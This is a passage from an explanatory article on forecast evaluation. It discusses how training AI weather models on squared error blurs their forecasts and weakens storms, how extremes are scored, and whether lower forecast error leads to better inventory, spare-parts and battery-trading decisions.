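A smooth forecast suits a user who wants a mean. Gneiting quotes the meteorologists Murphy and Daan, who argued in 1985 that forecasters should receive a "directive" stating what to forecast. If the directive is to forecast the expected value, mean squared error is an appropriate score. For example, a company that buys electricity at a fixed price can estimate next month's bill from the mean consumption for each hour, even though no actual day will look as smooth as the forecast.

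Means also have the practical advantage of adding up. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* considers two independent series like the one above, each averaging 2. Under MSE, the best forecasts are 2 for each series and 4 for the total. Under MAE, they are 1.68 for each series and 3.67 for the total, although the two series forecasts add up to only 3.36. A retailer that wants its shop forecasts to add up to its regional forecast therefore has a good reason to prefer squared error.

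Whether a damped forecast is biased depends on whether we start from the estimate or from the real flow. Gupta and colleagues calculated a slope for each case, using the Pitten model fitted by squared error. When the model's estimate was 1 unit above average, the real flow was about 0.96 units above average, so someone acting on the estimate would be nearly right on average. But when the real flow was 1 unit above average, the estimate was only about 0.77 units above. This second slope is the relevant one for someone who wants to know whether the model will show the full size of a flood. A user for whom a shortage does more harm than a surplus may need neither slope, and would be better served by a high quantile than by the mean.

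One number cannot describe both the expected outcome and the spread around it, and asking for the variance as a separate forecast does not fix this. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) notes that no score for the variance alone guarantees that the true value will score best on average, although a score for the mean and variance together can.

Probabilistic forecasts avoid the forced choice because they can have a smooth mean and still show how widely outcomes may vary. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, a model that gives the correct distribution around each conditional mean has an expected CRPS of 0.45. Stating only the conditional mean gives 0.64, and giving the same overall distribution whatever the past gives 0.56. If the model keeps the correct centre but halves the spread, its CRPS rises to 0.49. CRPS therefore penalises forecasts that are too confident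 as well as those that ignore the past.

Current models come fairly close to the right spread, at least on simulated data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecasting model from Google, by counting how often the outcome fell inside its 80% intervals. The outcome did so 78.8% of the time over the first 12 steps and 76.0% over steps 25 to 48. For an automatic version of the classical ARIMA method, the figures were 76.0% and 72.0%. Both models' intervals were slightly too narrow, especially over the later steps.

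## What did optimising average error do to AI weather forecasting?

AI weather models trained to minimise squared error now beat the leading physics-based forecast on most standard scores, even for weather that occurred after their training. But minimising squared error also made them produce blurred weather maps and underestimate the strength of storms.

A conventional forecast comes from a program that solves the physical equations of the atmosphere. The usual reference is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), especially HRES, its single high-resolution forecast. An AI weather model instead learns from past weather, mostly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the global atmosphere. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, takes the two latest states of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. It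 repeats this step using its own output to forecast up to ten days ahead. One version predicts 83 quantities, such as wind and temperature at 13 levels, at each point of a global grid, or about 86 million numbers per step. Training minimises a weighted average of the squared errors in these numbers.

### Lower error on new weather

According to Subich and colleagues, GraphCast and two other models from 2023, FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather, matched or beat HRES up to ten days ahead. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with HRES over land for 2020, a year outside the training data. GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most horizons, but Pangu-Weather did not. All three AI models had lower wind errors than HRES at nearly every horizon.

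ECMWF then built its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The version trained on squared error, AIFS Single, became operational on 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that it outperforms the IFS for the vast majority of variables and horizons. An ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed in July 2025 (Kocsis and Baran, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, 2026). An ensemble is a set of forecasts whose differences show how uncertain the outcome is. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report scores up to 25% better than the physics-based ensemble's. AIFS ENS was better for near-ground temperature at every horizon, but worse for near-ground wind.

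ECMWF upgraded both versions of AIFS on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). They now forecast ocean waves too, and Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that AIFS Single's wave-height errors are about 10% lower than those of the IFS. With the upgrade, ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and Microsoft's Aurora. The IFS still runs alongside AIFS and supplies its starting conditions.

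Other centres are also testing and developing AI models. The US weather agency NOAA has run GraphCast experimentally. Norway's meteorological institute has developed Bris, which forecasts the Nordic region at a resolution of 2.5 km and already beats operational physics-based systems on temperature, according to *Beyond Resolution* (2025).

The gains also appear on new data, so they are not a product of overused test data. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) trained the forerunner of AIFS ENS on data up to 2023 and scored it on February to September 2024. For most upper-air variables, its errors were 5–20% lower than those of the physics-based ensemble. However, changes in the input data can still increase errors. When ECMWF changed how the IFS estimates the current state of the atmosphere, the first AIFS version's errors in near-ground temperature were up to 20% higher in tests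 with the new estimates. Clare and colleagues report that further training on the new estimates removed the problem almost everywhere.

### The price of a misplaced storm

Squared error penalises a misplaced storm twice, just as it does a forecast peak that comes too late. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, give a formula for this double penalty. They treat a weather feature as a wave of amplitude $A$ and wavenumber $\ell$, which is roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe. If the forecast has the right shape but is displaced by an angle $d$, its mean squared error is

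$$A^2\,[1-\cos(\ell d)].$$

A forecast that omits the feature has an error of $A^2/2$. Leaving the feature out therefore scores better than misplacing it once $\cos(\ell d)$ falls below one half, or when the displacement exceeds a sixth of a wavelength. Garg and colleagues put this threshold at about half a wavelength, but their formula doesn't support that.

A model can also compromise by showing the feature at reduced strength. Suppose that it is equally likely to place the feature 50 km too far one way or the other. The strength with the lowest expected error is then $A\cos(\ell d)$, or zero if that is negative:

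| Wavelength | Error at full strength | Error if left out | Strength with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 km | 0.0008 $A^2$ | 0.5 $A^2$ | 99.9% |
| 1,000 km | 0.05 $A^2$ | 0.5 $A^2$ | 95% |
| 500 km | 0.19 $A^2$ | 0.5 $A^2$ | 81% |
| 300 km | 0.50 $A^2$ | 0.5 $A^2$ | 50% |
| 200 km | 1.00 $A^2$ | 0.5 $A^2$ | 0% |

A 50 km displacement adds little error for a planetary wave, but a forecast that misplaces a 200 km feature by that much would have a lower average error if it left the feature out. Garg and colleagues say the penalty for displacement is 1,600 times larger for the small feature ($\ell=200$) than for the large one ($\ell=5$). That figure relies on the approximation $\tfrac12A^2\ell^2d^2$, which holds only when the displacement is a small fraction of the wavelength. Here it is a quarter of the smaller wavelength, and the exact formula gives a ratio of about 1,300.

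### How far the blur spreads

Meteorologists can measure this smoothing with a spectrum, which shows how much energy a weather map contains at each wavelength. Garg and colleagues ran ten AI models from 30 starting dates and compared their spectra with ERA5's. One day ahead, most of the models' spectra stayed close to ERA5's. By day 5, forecasts from the seven models they class as trained on squared error had lost more than half the energy at wavelengths of about 500 km and below, in a measure of large-scale airflow. By day 15, the loss had spread to wavelengths of about 1,300 km.

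The seven models have very different designs, which suggests that the loss is the common cause. The other three, including AIFS ENS, were trained on different losses and kept their small-scale energy, though one of them, Nvidia's Atlas, had too much. But these three also differ from the seven in other ways, such as size and training data.

The training process gives more direct evidence. Subich and colleagues followed a coarse version of GraphCast as it learned to predict temperature patterns about 400 km across. The model quickly weakened these patterns to match how well it could predict them, then restored some of their strength as its predictions improved. When training moved on to forecasts of up to three days, the smoothing at long horizons increased. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) reports the same effect. When ECMWF researchers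 trained a variant of AIFS on forecasts of up to 72 hours, it damped even patterns more than 1,900 km across, so they trained on shorter forecasts instead.

Blurring lowers squared error, but the AI models' lead over HRES also reflects better information about average weather. GraphCast's designers compared their model with HRES after optimally blurring the forecasts and, according to Subich and colleagues, found that its lead was not just an effect of smoothing. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted each model's forecasts into probabilistic ones, fitted to the outcomes, and scored those by CRPS, so that no model gained from being smooth. In 2022, HRES was slightly ahead at one day, but Aurora was ahead at longer horizons for both temperature and wind.

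### Changing the loss

Subich and colleagues set out to remove the blur without giving up the single forecast. At each spatial scale, let $f$ be the strength of the patterns in the forecast, $o$ their strength in the real weather and $r$ the correlation between the two. The squared error is then a sum over scales of

$$(f-o)^2 + 2fo\,(1-r).$$

The first term penalises the wrong strength and the second penalises patterns in the wrong place. But a model can shrink the second term by lowering $f$, without placing anything better. The modified loss removes this option by replacing $fo$ with the larger of $f^2$ and $o^2$:

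$$(f-o)^2 + 2\max(f^2,o^2)\,(1-r).$$

With $o=1$ and $r=0.6$, damping the forecast from $f=1$ to $f=0.6$ lowers the squared error, as in the earlier example, but raises the modified loss from 0.80 to 0.96. The modified loss is lowest when the forecast strength matches the observed strength ($f=o$), however poor the correlation.

The researchers applied this loss to a finished GraphCast model for about 26 GPU-days, whereas training a model of similar size from scratch takes about a GPU-year. They report that its effective resolution, the smallest scale at which its maps are realistic, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. This is a large improvement, but only roughly eightfold, because the two figures rest on different criteria. The first is the scale at which the original model's five-day forecasts have lost a quarter of the energy, and the second is the scale at which the modified model's long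 forecasts begin to show too much energy.

The modified model also forecast more realistic storms. For tropical cyclones between June and September 2022, the original GraphCast forecast winds that were too weak, and the error grew further into the forecast. The modified model's storms were about as strong as those in ECMWF's analysis of the weather, which are also somewhat too weak. Both models located the storms equally well. The modified model's forecasts of strong winds at North American weather stations were also more realistic. Extreme temperatures were already realistic in the original, probably because they depend heavily on elevation.

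To check the overall accuracy, Subich and colleagues grouped nine forecasts that started 12 hours apart into a makeshift ensemble. They also gave GraphCast the same amount of extra training on ordinary squared error and on absolute error. These are the changes in CRPS from the original model at five days, where a negative number is an improvement:

| Loss in extra training | Large-scale flow (500 hPa) | Temperature (850 hPa) | Humidity (700 hPa) | Wind (850 hPa) |
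|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −2.6% | −3.9% | +0.6% | −0.4% |
| Absolute error | −4.4% | −5.4% | −4.6% | −2.0% |
| Modified loss | −4.6% | −5.5% | −2.5% | +0.1% |

Some of the gain came from more training, and absolute error did about as well as the modified loss or better. A researcher who looked only at this table would have little reason to choose the modified loss, although it was the only one that kept the fine detail. The modified loss also made short-range rainfall forecasts worse, because rain is patchy and never negative, which makes it hard to describe with waves.

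### Training an ensemble instead

ECMWF's ensemble avoids the blur by training on CRPS. Each member of AIFS ENS receives different random noise, so the same starting weather leads to different forecasts. For $M$ members $x_j$ and an outcome $y$, the version of CRPS that corrects for a small ensemble is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_j |x_j-y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_j\sum_k |x_j-x_k|.$$

AIFS ENS uses a slight variation of this formula. The first term is the members' average error, and the second lowers the score when the members differ. Suppose the wind at some point will be either 0 or 10, with equal probability, depending on which way a storm turns. Two members that both forecast 5 score 5. Two that each pick 0 or 10 at random also have an average error of 5, but they differ by 5 on average, and half of that is subtracted, so their expected score is 2.5. Under squared error, the two forecasts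 of 5 would score better, because picking at random doubles the expected squared error.

Lang and colleagues found no visible blurring in the ensemble members even after ten days, but the new objective caused other distortions. In an early version, spurious small-scale detail built up as the forecast went on. They fixed this by stopping the model from carrying fine detail from one step to the next. The loss also weighted each level of the atmosphere in proportion to its air pressure, so the level at 50 hPa, high in the stratosphere, counted a twentieth as much as the one near the ground. Forecasts for the stratosphere were worse than the IFS's, and Lang and colleagues suspect the weights are the cause. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) describes the loss used in version 2 of AIFS ENS, which is designed to account for several spatial scales.

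GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a plausible weather map. Repeating this with new noise produces an ensemble. GenCast also trains on squared error, but the error measures how well it removes noise, so the finished forecast is a sample of possible weather instead of an average. Squared error is therefore harmful only when it applies directly to an uncertain outcome. GenCast needs more computation than AIFS ENS because a diffusion model must run many times for each forecast step, whereas AIFS ENS runs once. Lang and Magnusson report that the CRPS-trained model was also more accurate than diffusion models in ECMWF's tests.

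A realistic ensemble can still miss the size of an extreme. When Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in a day to the southern Alps in April 2025, both ECMWF ensembles indicated an extreme event but underestimated the rainfall, AIFS ENS by more than the physics-based ensemble. A likely reason is AIFS ENS's coarser grid, about 30 km against 9 km. Two weeks later, AIFS ENS forecast the temperatures of a French heatwave more accurately than the physics-based ensemble did.

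### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues tested extremes more systematically. They defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with each grid point and time counted separately. For these records, HRES had lower errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at almost every forecast horizon. The AI models forecast too few records and made them too mild. Their error grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to extrapolate beyond their training data.

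But scoring only the cases in which a record occurred favours a model that forecasts too many, because its false alarms never count. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. Biegert and colleagues, whose team includes the lead author of the record study, examined it with forecasts for 2022. Their miss and false-alarm rates imply the following results for every 100 records that occurred, over horizons from one to ten days:

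| Model | Heat: forecast correctly | Heat: false alarms | Wind: forecast correctly | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 99 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 9 | 19 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 10 | 5 |

HRES catches about twice as many heat records as Aurora but raises nine times as many false alarms. It scores better when the evaluation includes only records that actually occurred. When the squared error covers every case in which either the forecast or the outcome exceeds the record, the AI models generally score better at longer horizons. That score isn't neutral either, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. When Biegert and colleagues separated the information in the forecasts from their calibration, the models contained similar amounts of information about records, with Pangu-Weather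 somewhat behind. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds that, after recalibration, GraphCast and FuXi are the most informative in most settings.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the objection. HRES also did better when they selected cases in which the forecast, rather than the outcome, broke the record, and when they varied the threshold for predicting an event. A model that was only too cautious could have narrowed the gap with a lower threshold. The studies cover different years, model versions and reference data, so there may still be some weakness in extrapolation that smoothing doesn't explain.

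When both forecasts are ensembles, the comparison is no longer between a conditional mean and a single possible outcome. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared a physics-based ensemble with operational versions of GenCast and WeatherNext 2, a newer Google model trained on CRPS, for heat over land in 2022. Depending on the horizon, 39–45% of record temperatures were higher than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. Three days ahead, the two AI models' probabilities for record heat scored 21% and 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's. They also beat a statistically corrected version of that ensemble, which scored 14% better than the raw one.

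The same study helps to explain why the AI models did worse in the earlier comparison. For record temperatures, HRES forecast higher values than the mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of cases, with much lower error. Averaging therefore makes physics-based forecasts less accurate on records too.

The size of the AI lead depends on what counts as the true temperature. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis agreed on only 317,268 temperature records, about half of those in ERA5 and 40% of those in the analysis. The AI ensembles' results were mixed when measured against ERA5, but they led again, by 7–19% on records, when measured against 5,778 weather stations.

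Heat is also the easiest case for AI models, since smoothing hardly affects temperature near the ground. Wind is harder for them. The squared-error models missed at least nine in ten wind records, and AIFS ENS did worse than the physics-based ensemble on ordinary wind near the ground. Wessel and colleagues did not test wind, so physics-based models may well keep their advantage on it.

### Why meteorologists noticed

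Meteorologists had described the double penalty by 1995, long before neural networks were trained on global weather. At the time, it was mainly a problem for verifying forecasts, because a sharper physics-based model could score worse than a blurry one. Developers did not build the physics-based models by minimising that score, so the models kept producing realistic storms. Once squared error became the training objective, the same flaw affected the forecasts themselves. This fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because weakening a storm in the forecast lowers the error without improving the prediction of where the storm will go.

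The distortion was visible because weather centres already measured much more than average error. Energy spectra showed the missing energy. Separate checks of cyclone position and strength showed that GraphCast predicted position well but strength poorly, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden. ECMWF agrees headline scores with its member states, and ECMWF (2025) publishes supplementary scores beside them to give a fuller picture.

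These checks can justify a change even when the scores do not. Forecasts from version 2 of AIFS Single are somewhat less smooth, and the large circulation of rising and sinking air in the tropics has a realistic shape and strength. Clare and colleagues write that these improvements "did not translate directly into better verification scores". A researcher competing on a results table would therefore have had no reason to make them.

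Meteorologists also know from physics and long experience what a plausible storm looks like, so they can recognise an implausible forecast even when its average error is low. Most forecasting researchers lack this advantage. The standard time-series benchmarks have no comparable reference for the oil temperature of an electrical transformer or the traffic on a road.

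## Does a lower error lead to better decisions?

Suppose that a shop orders a perishable product every morning. Demand will be 80 or 120 units, with equal probability. Each lost sale costs the shop 9, and each leftover unit costs it 1. A forecast of 100, the mean, has the lowest MSE. But if the shop orders exactly the forecast amount, it does far better with a forecast of 120:

| Forecast and order | Cost if demand is 80 | Cost if demand is 120 | Expected cost | MSE | MAE |
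|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 360 | 180 | 800 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 180 | 100 | 400 | 20 |
| 120 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 800 | 20 |

The forecast of 120 has twice the MSE of the forecast of 100 but a fifth of the cost. The forecasts of 80 and 120 have the same MSE and the same MAE, but the forecast of 80 costs nine times as much. Both scores ignore the direction of an error, which matters to a shop that loses more from running out than from ordering too much.

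### The best order is a quantile

Write $c_u$ for the cost of a lost sale, $c_o$ for the cost of a leftover unit, and $F(Q)$ for the probability that demand is no higher than the order $Q$. Adding one more unit to the order prevents a lost sale with probability $1-F(Q)$ and adds to the leftovers with probability $F(Q)$. The expected saving and the expected waste balance when

$$c_u\,[1-F(Q)] = c_o\,F(Q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad F(Q^*) = \frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}.$$

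With a cost of 9 for each unit short and 1 for each unit left over, the best order is the 0.9 quantile of demand. $F(Q)$ is only 0.5 for any order from 80 up to just below 120, so each added unit lowers the expected cost until the order reaches 120.

Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026) express the same rule with prices in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*. A seller who buys at $c$, sells at $p$ and throws away the leftovers should order the $(p-c)/p$ quantile of demand. Buying at 1 and selling at 10 gives 0.9, as in the example. If the purchase price rises to 9, the quantile drops to 0.1 and the best order falls to 80, although demand has not changed.

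One reply is that the forecast of 100 is the correct mean, and the shop's mistake was to order the mean. A probabilistic forecast that gave 80 and 120 a probability of one half each would have led the shop to order 120. Even with a point forecast, companies usually add a safety stock based on the size of past errors. The errors here have a standard deviation of 20. If the shop assumes they are normally distributed, it adds 1.28 standard deviations to reach the 0.9 quantile and orders about 126. The assumption is wrong, but the expected cost still falls from 100 to about 26.

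A company that adds a safety stock can gain from a lower squared error. Petropoulos, Wang and Disney (2019), in *The inventory performance of forecasting methods*, give a formula for the ideal case, in which stock levels follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected cost per period is then

$$\sigma\,(c_u+c_o)\;\varphi\!\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}\right)\right],$$

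where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve and $\Phi^{-1}$ gives its quantiles. With costs of 9 and 1, this is about $1.75\,\sigma$. If the forecasts are unbiased and the safety stock is constant, $\sigma$ equals the RMSE of the demand forecast for the delivery period, so a 10% lower RMSE saves 10% of the cost. The unequal costs affect how much stock to hold but not which model to choose.

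The reply therefore holds when a company knows the distribution of its forecast errors. But real errors are seldom normal, and companies must estimate their spread. Petropoulos and colleagues say that their own data violate the assumptions of normal errors and a known spread, so whether accuracy predicts cost has to be tested.

### Accuracy and stock control on M3 and M5 data

Petropoulos and colleagues tested 11 forecasting methods on 334 monthly industrial series from the M3 competition of 2000. They simulated a warehouse with monthly orders large enough to cover forecast demand until delivery, plus a safety stock. Delivery took between 1 and 12 months, and the target was to have stock available in 90%, 95% or 99% of months. They scored each method by a combination of its holding cost, the variance of its orders and the share of months that ended with stock on hand.

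The more accurate methods mostly had better stock performance, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between the two measures. The three methods with the highest MASE (the naive forecast and two versions of exponential smoothing with a trend) also had the worst stock performance. MAPA, which combines forecasts made from monthly, quarterly and longer totals, had the second-lowest error and the best stock performance.

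The agreement is weaker among similar methods. Without the worst three, the rank correlation falls to 0.52, although some fall is normal when comparing only the top of a list. An automatic version of exponential smoothing came third on error but seventh on stock. Apart from MAPA, however, these eight methods showed no statistically significant differences in stock performance.

The naive forecast did badly in the warehouse even though it had the smallest average bias. If delivery takes 12 months and demand rises by one unit this month, the naive method raises its forecast for the whole delivery period by 12 units, so orders swing far more than demand. In the simulation with a 12-month delivery time, the naive method's month-to-month forecast changes had 88 times the variance of demand, compared with 11 times for MAPA.

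These results are some evidence against a Goodhart effect. Researchers published MAPA and the automatic methods after the M3 competition, when low forecast error was the usual goal. If pursuing low error had weakened its link to usefulness, the newer methods should have had lower errors without better stock control. Instead, MAPA and a combination of two automatic methods had the lowest errors and ranked first and third on stock control. But the comparison covers only a few fairly simple methods.

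Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found similar agreement between error and cost with neural networks. They tested seven models on 28 days of food sales in Californian Walmart stores, using data from the M5 competition. When a shortage cost five times as much as a leftover unit, the correlation between the models' ranks on RMSE and on cost was 0.93. The best network reduced the cost by 18.7% compared with the naive forecast.

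The choice between the two best models still depended on the costs. An LSTM, a network that reads a series step by step, had the lower RMSE and MAE. A convolutional network, which looks for patterns across a stretch of values, had fewer shortages but more leftovers. These are their average daily costs when a leftover unit costs 1:

| Cost of a shortage | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
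| 1 (cost equals MAE) | 1.243 | 1.293 |
| 2 | 1.858 | 1.888 |
| 5 | 3.704 | 3.674 |
| 10 | 6.781 | 6.652 |

Based on these figures, using the LSTM costs less when a shortage costs less than 3.5 times as much as a leftover unit, and using the convolutional network costs less above that. The simulated shops ordered exactly the amount in the point forecast, with no safety stock, and met only 53% to 63% of demand. With a sensible safety stock, the models' ranking could change again.

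Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, looked for such dependence across the M5 data. They simulated stock control using quantile forecasts from popular methods and added up the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales. Accuracy mattered more when holding costs were similar to or larger than the cost of lost sales. When lost sales cost more, the best method was not always the most accurate, especially for products that sell irregularly and for short delivery and review periods. Ordering the mean forecast cannot explain this result, because the methods supplied quantiles.

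### Fitting a model to a service target

If low error is an imperfect guide to stock performance, forecasters can instead choose a model's settings by simulating stock performance. Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019), in *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, tried this on 229 products from a British maker of household cleaning and hygiene goods. They used simple exponential smoothing, which moves its forecast part of the way towards each new observation. The usual way to choose the size of that step and the starting level is to minimise squared error on past data. They instead simulated past stock levels and chose the values that brought the share of weeks with stock available closest to a target.

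The alternative made the forecasts less accurate but also less biased on the 52 weeks of test data. These are the changes from the usual approach:

| Delivery time and target | Error in weekly demand | Error in total demand until delivery | Size of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks, 90% | +3.3% | +8.6% | −32.2% |
| 3 weeks, 99% | +6.2% | +15.7% | −62.4% |
| 5 weeks, 90% | +0.9% | +2.8% | −25.5% |
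| 5 weeks, 99% | +2.3% | +8.9% | −52.7% |

Kourentzes and colleagues report accuracy losses of up to 9%, but their results include a loss of 15.7%. In the simulation, the less accurate forecasts still brought service closer to the target and led to fewer shortages for a given amount of stock.

Part of the improvement probably came from larger safety stocks. In the paper's formula, a larger smoothing step gives a larger safety stock. For one product, minimising squared error gave a step of 0.033, and fitting to the service target gave 0.356. With the same weekly forecast error, the larger step raises the safety stock by 34% for a three-week delivery time and by 67% for five weeks. A company might therefore get some of the benefit by keeping the more accurate forecast and correcting its safety stock.

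### Spare parts and the benefit of forecasting too much

Accuracy and service conflict most clearly for spare parts, which customers may order only a few times a year. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026) compared 38 forecasting methods on data from a logistics company that is assessed under its contract on complete orders, meaning those for which every part is available. If each part is in stock 90% of the time, independently of the others, the company can fill only 59% of five-part orders.

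They replayed 20,330 real orders, using the same stock rule and the same safety factor for every method. The rank correlation between accuracy and service was −0.56, so the more accurate methods generally filled fewer orders. The table gives a selection of the methods, with stock relative to the naive method's:

| Method | Accuracy rank | Stock held | Orders filled completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 1 | 0.96 | 56% |
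| TimesFM (pretrained) | 8 | 0.37 | 54% |
| Naive | 11 | 1.00 | 63% |
| TSB | 15 | 1.22 | 79% |
| Moirai (pretrained) | 34 | 1.38 | 72% |
| Croston | 35 | 1.42 | 86% |
| ADIDA | 37 | 1.49 | 91% |

Croston, TSB and ADIDA are specialist methods for irregular demand. They forecast too much in months when nobody orders, which raises their error but leaves extra parts on the shelf for a sudden large order. TimesFM's forecasts were too low overall, so the company would have held few parts and run out often.

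Extra stock explains much of the difference in service, but it also matters which parts a method stocks. The weighted moving average held only 4% less stock than the naive method, but the share of orders it filled was seven percentage points lower. Moirai held more stock than TSB but filled fewer orders.

To isolate the effect of bias, Chin and colleagues multiplied TimesFM's forecasts for 500 parts by a constant. A factor of 0.75 gave the lowest error, but the company could then fully meet demand in 58.5% of the periods when there was any, compared with 63.6% without scaling. A factor of about 1.39 removed most of the bias and raised the share to 67.7%, but required 76% more stock.

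The history of Croston's method suggests how optimising accuracy can reduce a forecast's value. Researchers developed TSB partly to correct Croston's tendency to overestimate demand. In Chin and colleagues' comparison, TSB ranks 20 places higher on accuracy but fills 79% of orders, against Croston's 86%. This resembles a Goodhart effect, though TSB also needs 14% less stock. Chin and colleagues don't calculate the combined cost of stock and missed orders, so their results can't show which method would earn the company more.

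The reply about safety stock also applies here. When Chin and colleagues gave each method the safety factor that minimised its own costs, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. It was −0.38 when they used the factor that maximised each method's service. Better tuning removed much of the conflict, but accuracy was still not a good guide to service.

The conflict also depends on the data. The company received no orders for 70% of its parts in an average month. The correlation between accuracy and a simpler measure of service was only −0.17 on a public set of spare-parts data, but +0.36 on a sample of M5 products, about 95% of which sold in an average test month.

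### Battery trading

A battery operator buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. In *When Forecast Accuracy Fails*, Falezza (2026) argues that the operator mainly needs to know the order of future prices, not their exact levels. A forecast that is €20 too high at every hour still identifies the best hours to buy and sell.

Falezza measures order by Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. It is the share of pairs of time slots that the forecast puts in the right order, minus the share that it puts in the wrong order. A $\tau$ of 0.9 means that 95% of the pairs are in the right order. In a simulation of a 10 MW battery on the German market for last-minute electricity trades, four forecasts gave these results for 2023–2025:

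| Forecast | MAE (€/MWh) | $\tau$ | Share of perfect-foresight revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's prices | 30.1 | 0.000 | 32.8% |
| Machine-learning model | 2.75 | 0.918 | 99.2% |
| Based on day-ahead auction prices | 2.22 | 0.928 | 99.5% |
| Hybrid of model and auction prices | 1.30 | 0.948 | 99.7% |

MAE and revenue rank the forecasts in the same order, so choosing by MAE would have led to the most profitable choice. However, the gains in revenue diminish as MAE falls. Reducing MAE from 30.1 to 2.75 triples the revenue, while halving it from there adds half a percentage point. Falezza estimates that this last improvement is worth less than €9 a day to a battery that earns about €1,750 a day.

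To find out how much accuracy is enough, Falezza ran 24,000 simulations with artificial forecasts, made by mixing the true prices with random noise. Above a $\tau$ of roughly 0.85 to 0.95, the battery captured 97% to 100% of the revenue possible with perfect foresight. But adding noise changes both the levels and the order of the prices, so this experiment can't show which matters. The threshold also depends on the method used to make the forecasts, and was 0.95 to 0.99 for two methods that kept the full spread of the prices.

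Price levels must matter to some extent, because storing electricity costs money. The simulated battery returns 90.25% of the energy it takes in, and Falezza sets wear at €4 per MWh. Suppose the forecast is €50 now and €70 later, but the later price turns out to be €55. The forecast puts the two prices in the right order, but the operator buys a megawatt-hour for €50 and sells what remains of it for €49.64. After wear, the trade loses about €4, so an operator who knew both prices would not have made it.

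Forecast error is less closely related to profit when the forecasts are used for trading in the day-ahead auction. Falezza cites a 2025 study by Uniejewski and colleagues, which found that MAE and RMSE correlated only weakly with the profits of a battery trading in that auction, and that measures of rank predicted those profits better.

*Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) presents a method that had the lowest RMSE in nearly all years and datasets but no advantage in economic results. On the European exchange EPEX, improvements in RMSE seemed unrelated to improvements in profit per trade. The relation was more visible on the Iberian and New England markets, but only the most accurate methods did better economically than the benchmark.

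### Forecasts that keep changing

A single error score also doesn't measure how much the forecast for a given day changes as that day approaches. These changes are costly if someone has already acted on an earlier forecast. Van Belle and colleagues simulate a seller who can order three periods before a sale, then add or cancel units two periods and one period before it, with late changes costing more than early ones.

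The seller chooses between two forecasters. Half of each forecast distribution is correct, and the other half is centred 8 units too high or too low at first, then 4 units, then 2. The stable forecaster stays on the same side of the truth, while the unstable one switches sides with every update. Their CRPS is almost identical at each stage: 2.91 at first, then 1.43 and 1.44, then 0.83 for both. The seller's average profit nevertheless differs:

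| Selling price and strategy | Unstable | Stable | Gain from stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, order the best quantile at each stage | 162.46 | 163.81 | 0.8% |
| 10, order the median first and the best quantile last | 162.40 | 164.41 | 1.2% |
| 10, wait until the last stage | 150.67 | 150.67 | 0 |
| 5, order the best quantile at each stage | 63.61 | 64.96 | 2.1% |
| 5, order the median first and the best quantile last | 63.21 | 65.39 | 3.5% |
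| 5, wait until the last stage | 52.26 | 52.26 | 0 |

Stability doesn't help a seller who waits to order, because that seller uses only the final forecast. But waiting misses the lower early prices and earns less with either forecaster. Van Belle and colleagues built the two forecasters to differ only in stability and chose the costs of changing an order themselves. Their example therefore shows that stability can matter, but not how much it is worth to a real company.

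A model that never updates its forecast would be perfectly stable but often useless. Stability therefore makes sense for choosing between forecasts of similar accuracy, just as Green and colleagues recommend using the realism measure for near-ties.

### Decisions that make little use of the forecast

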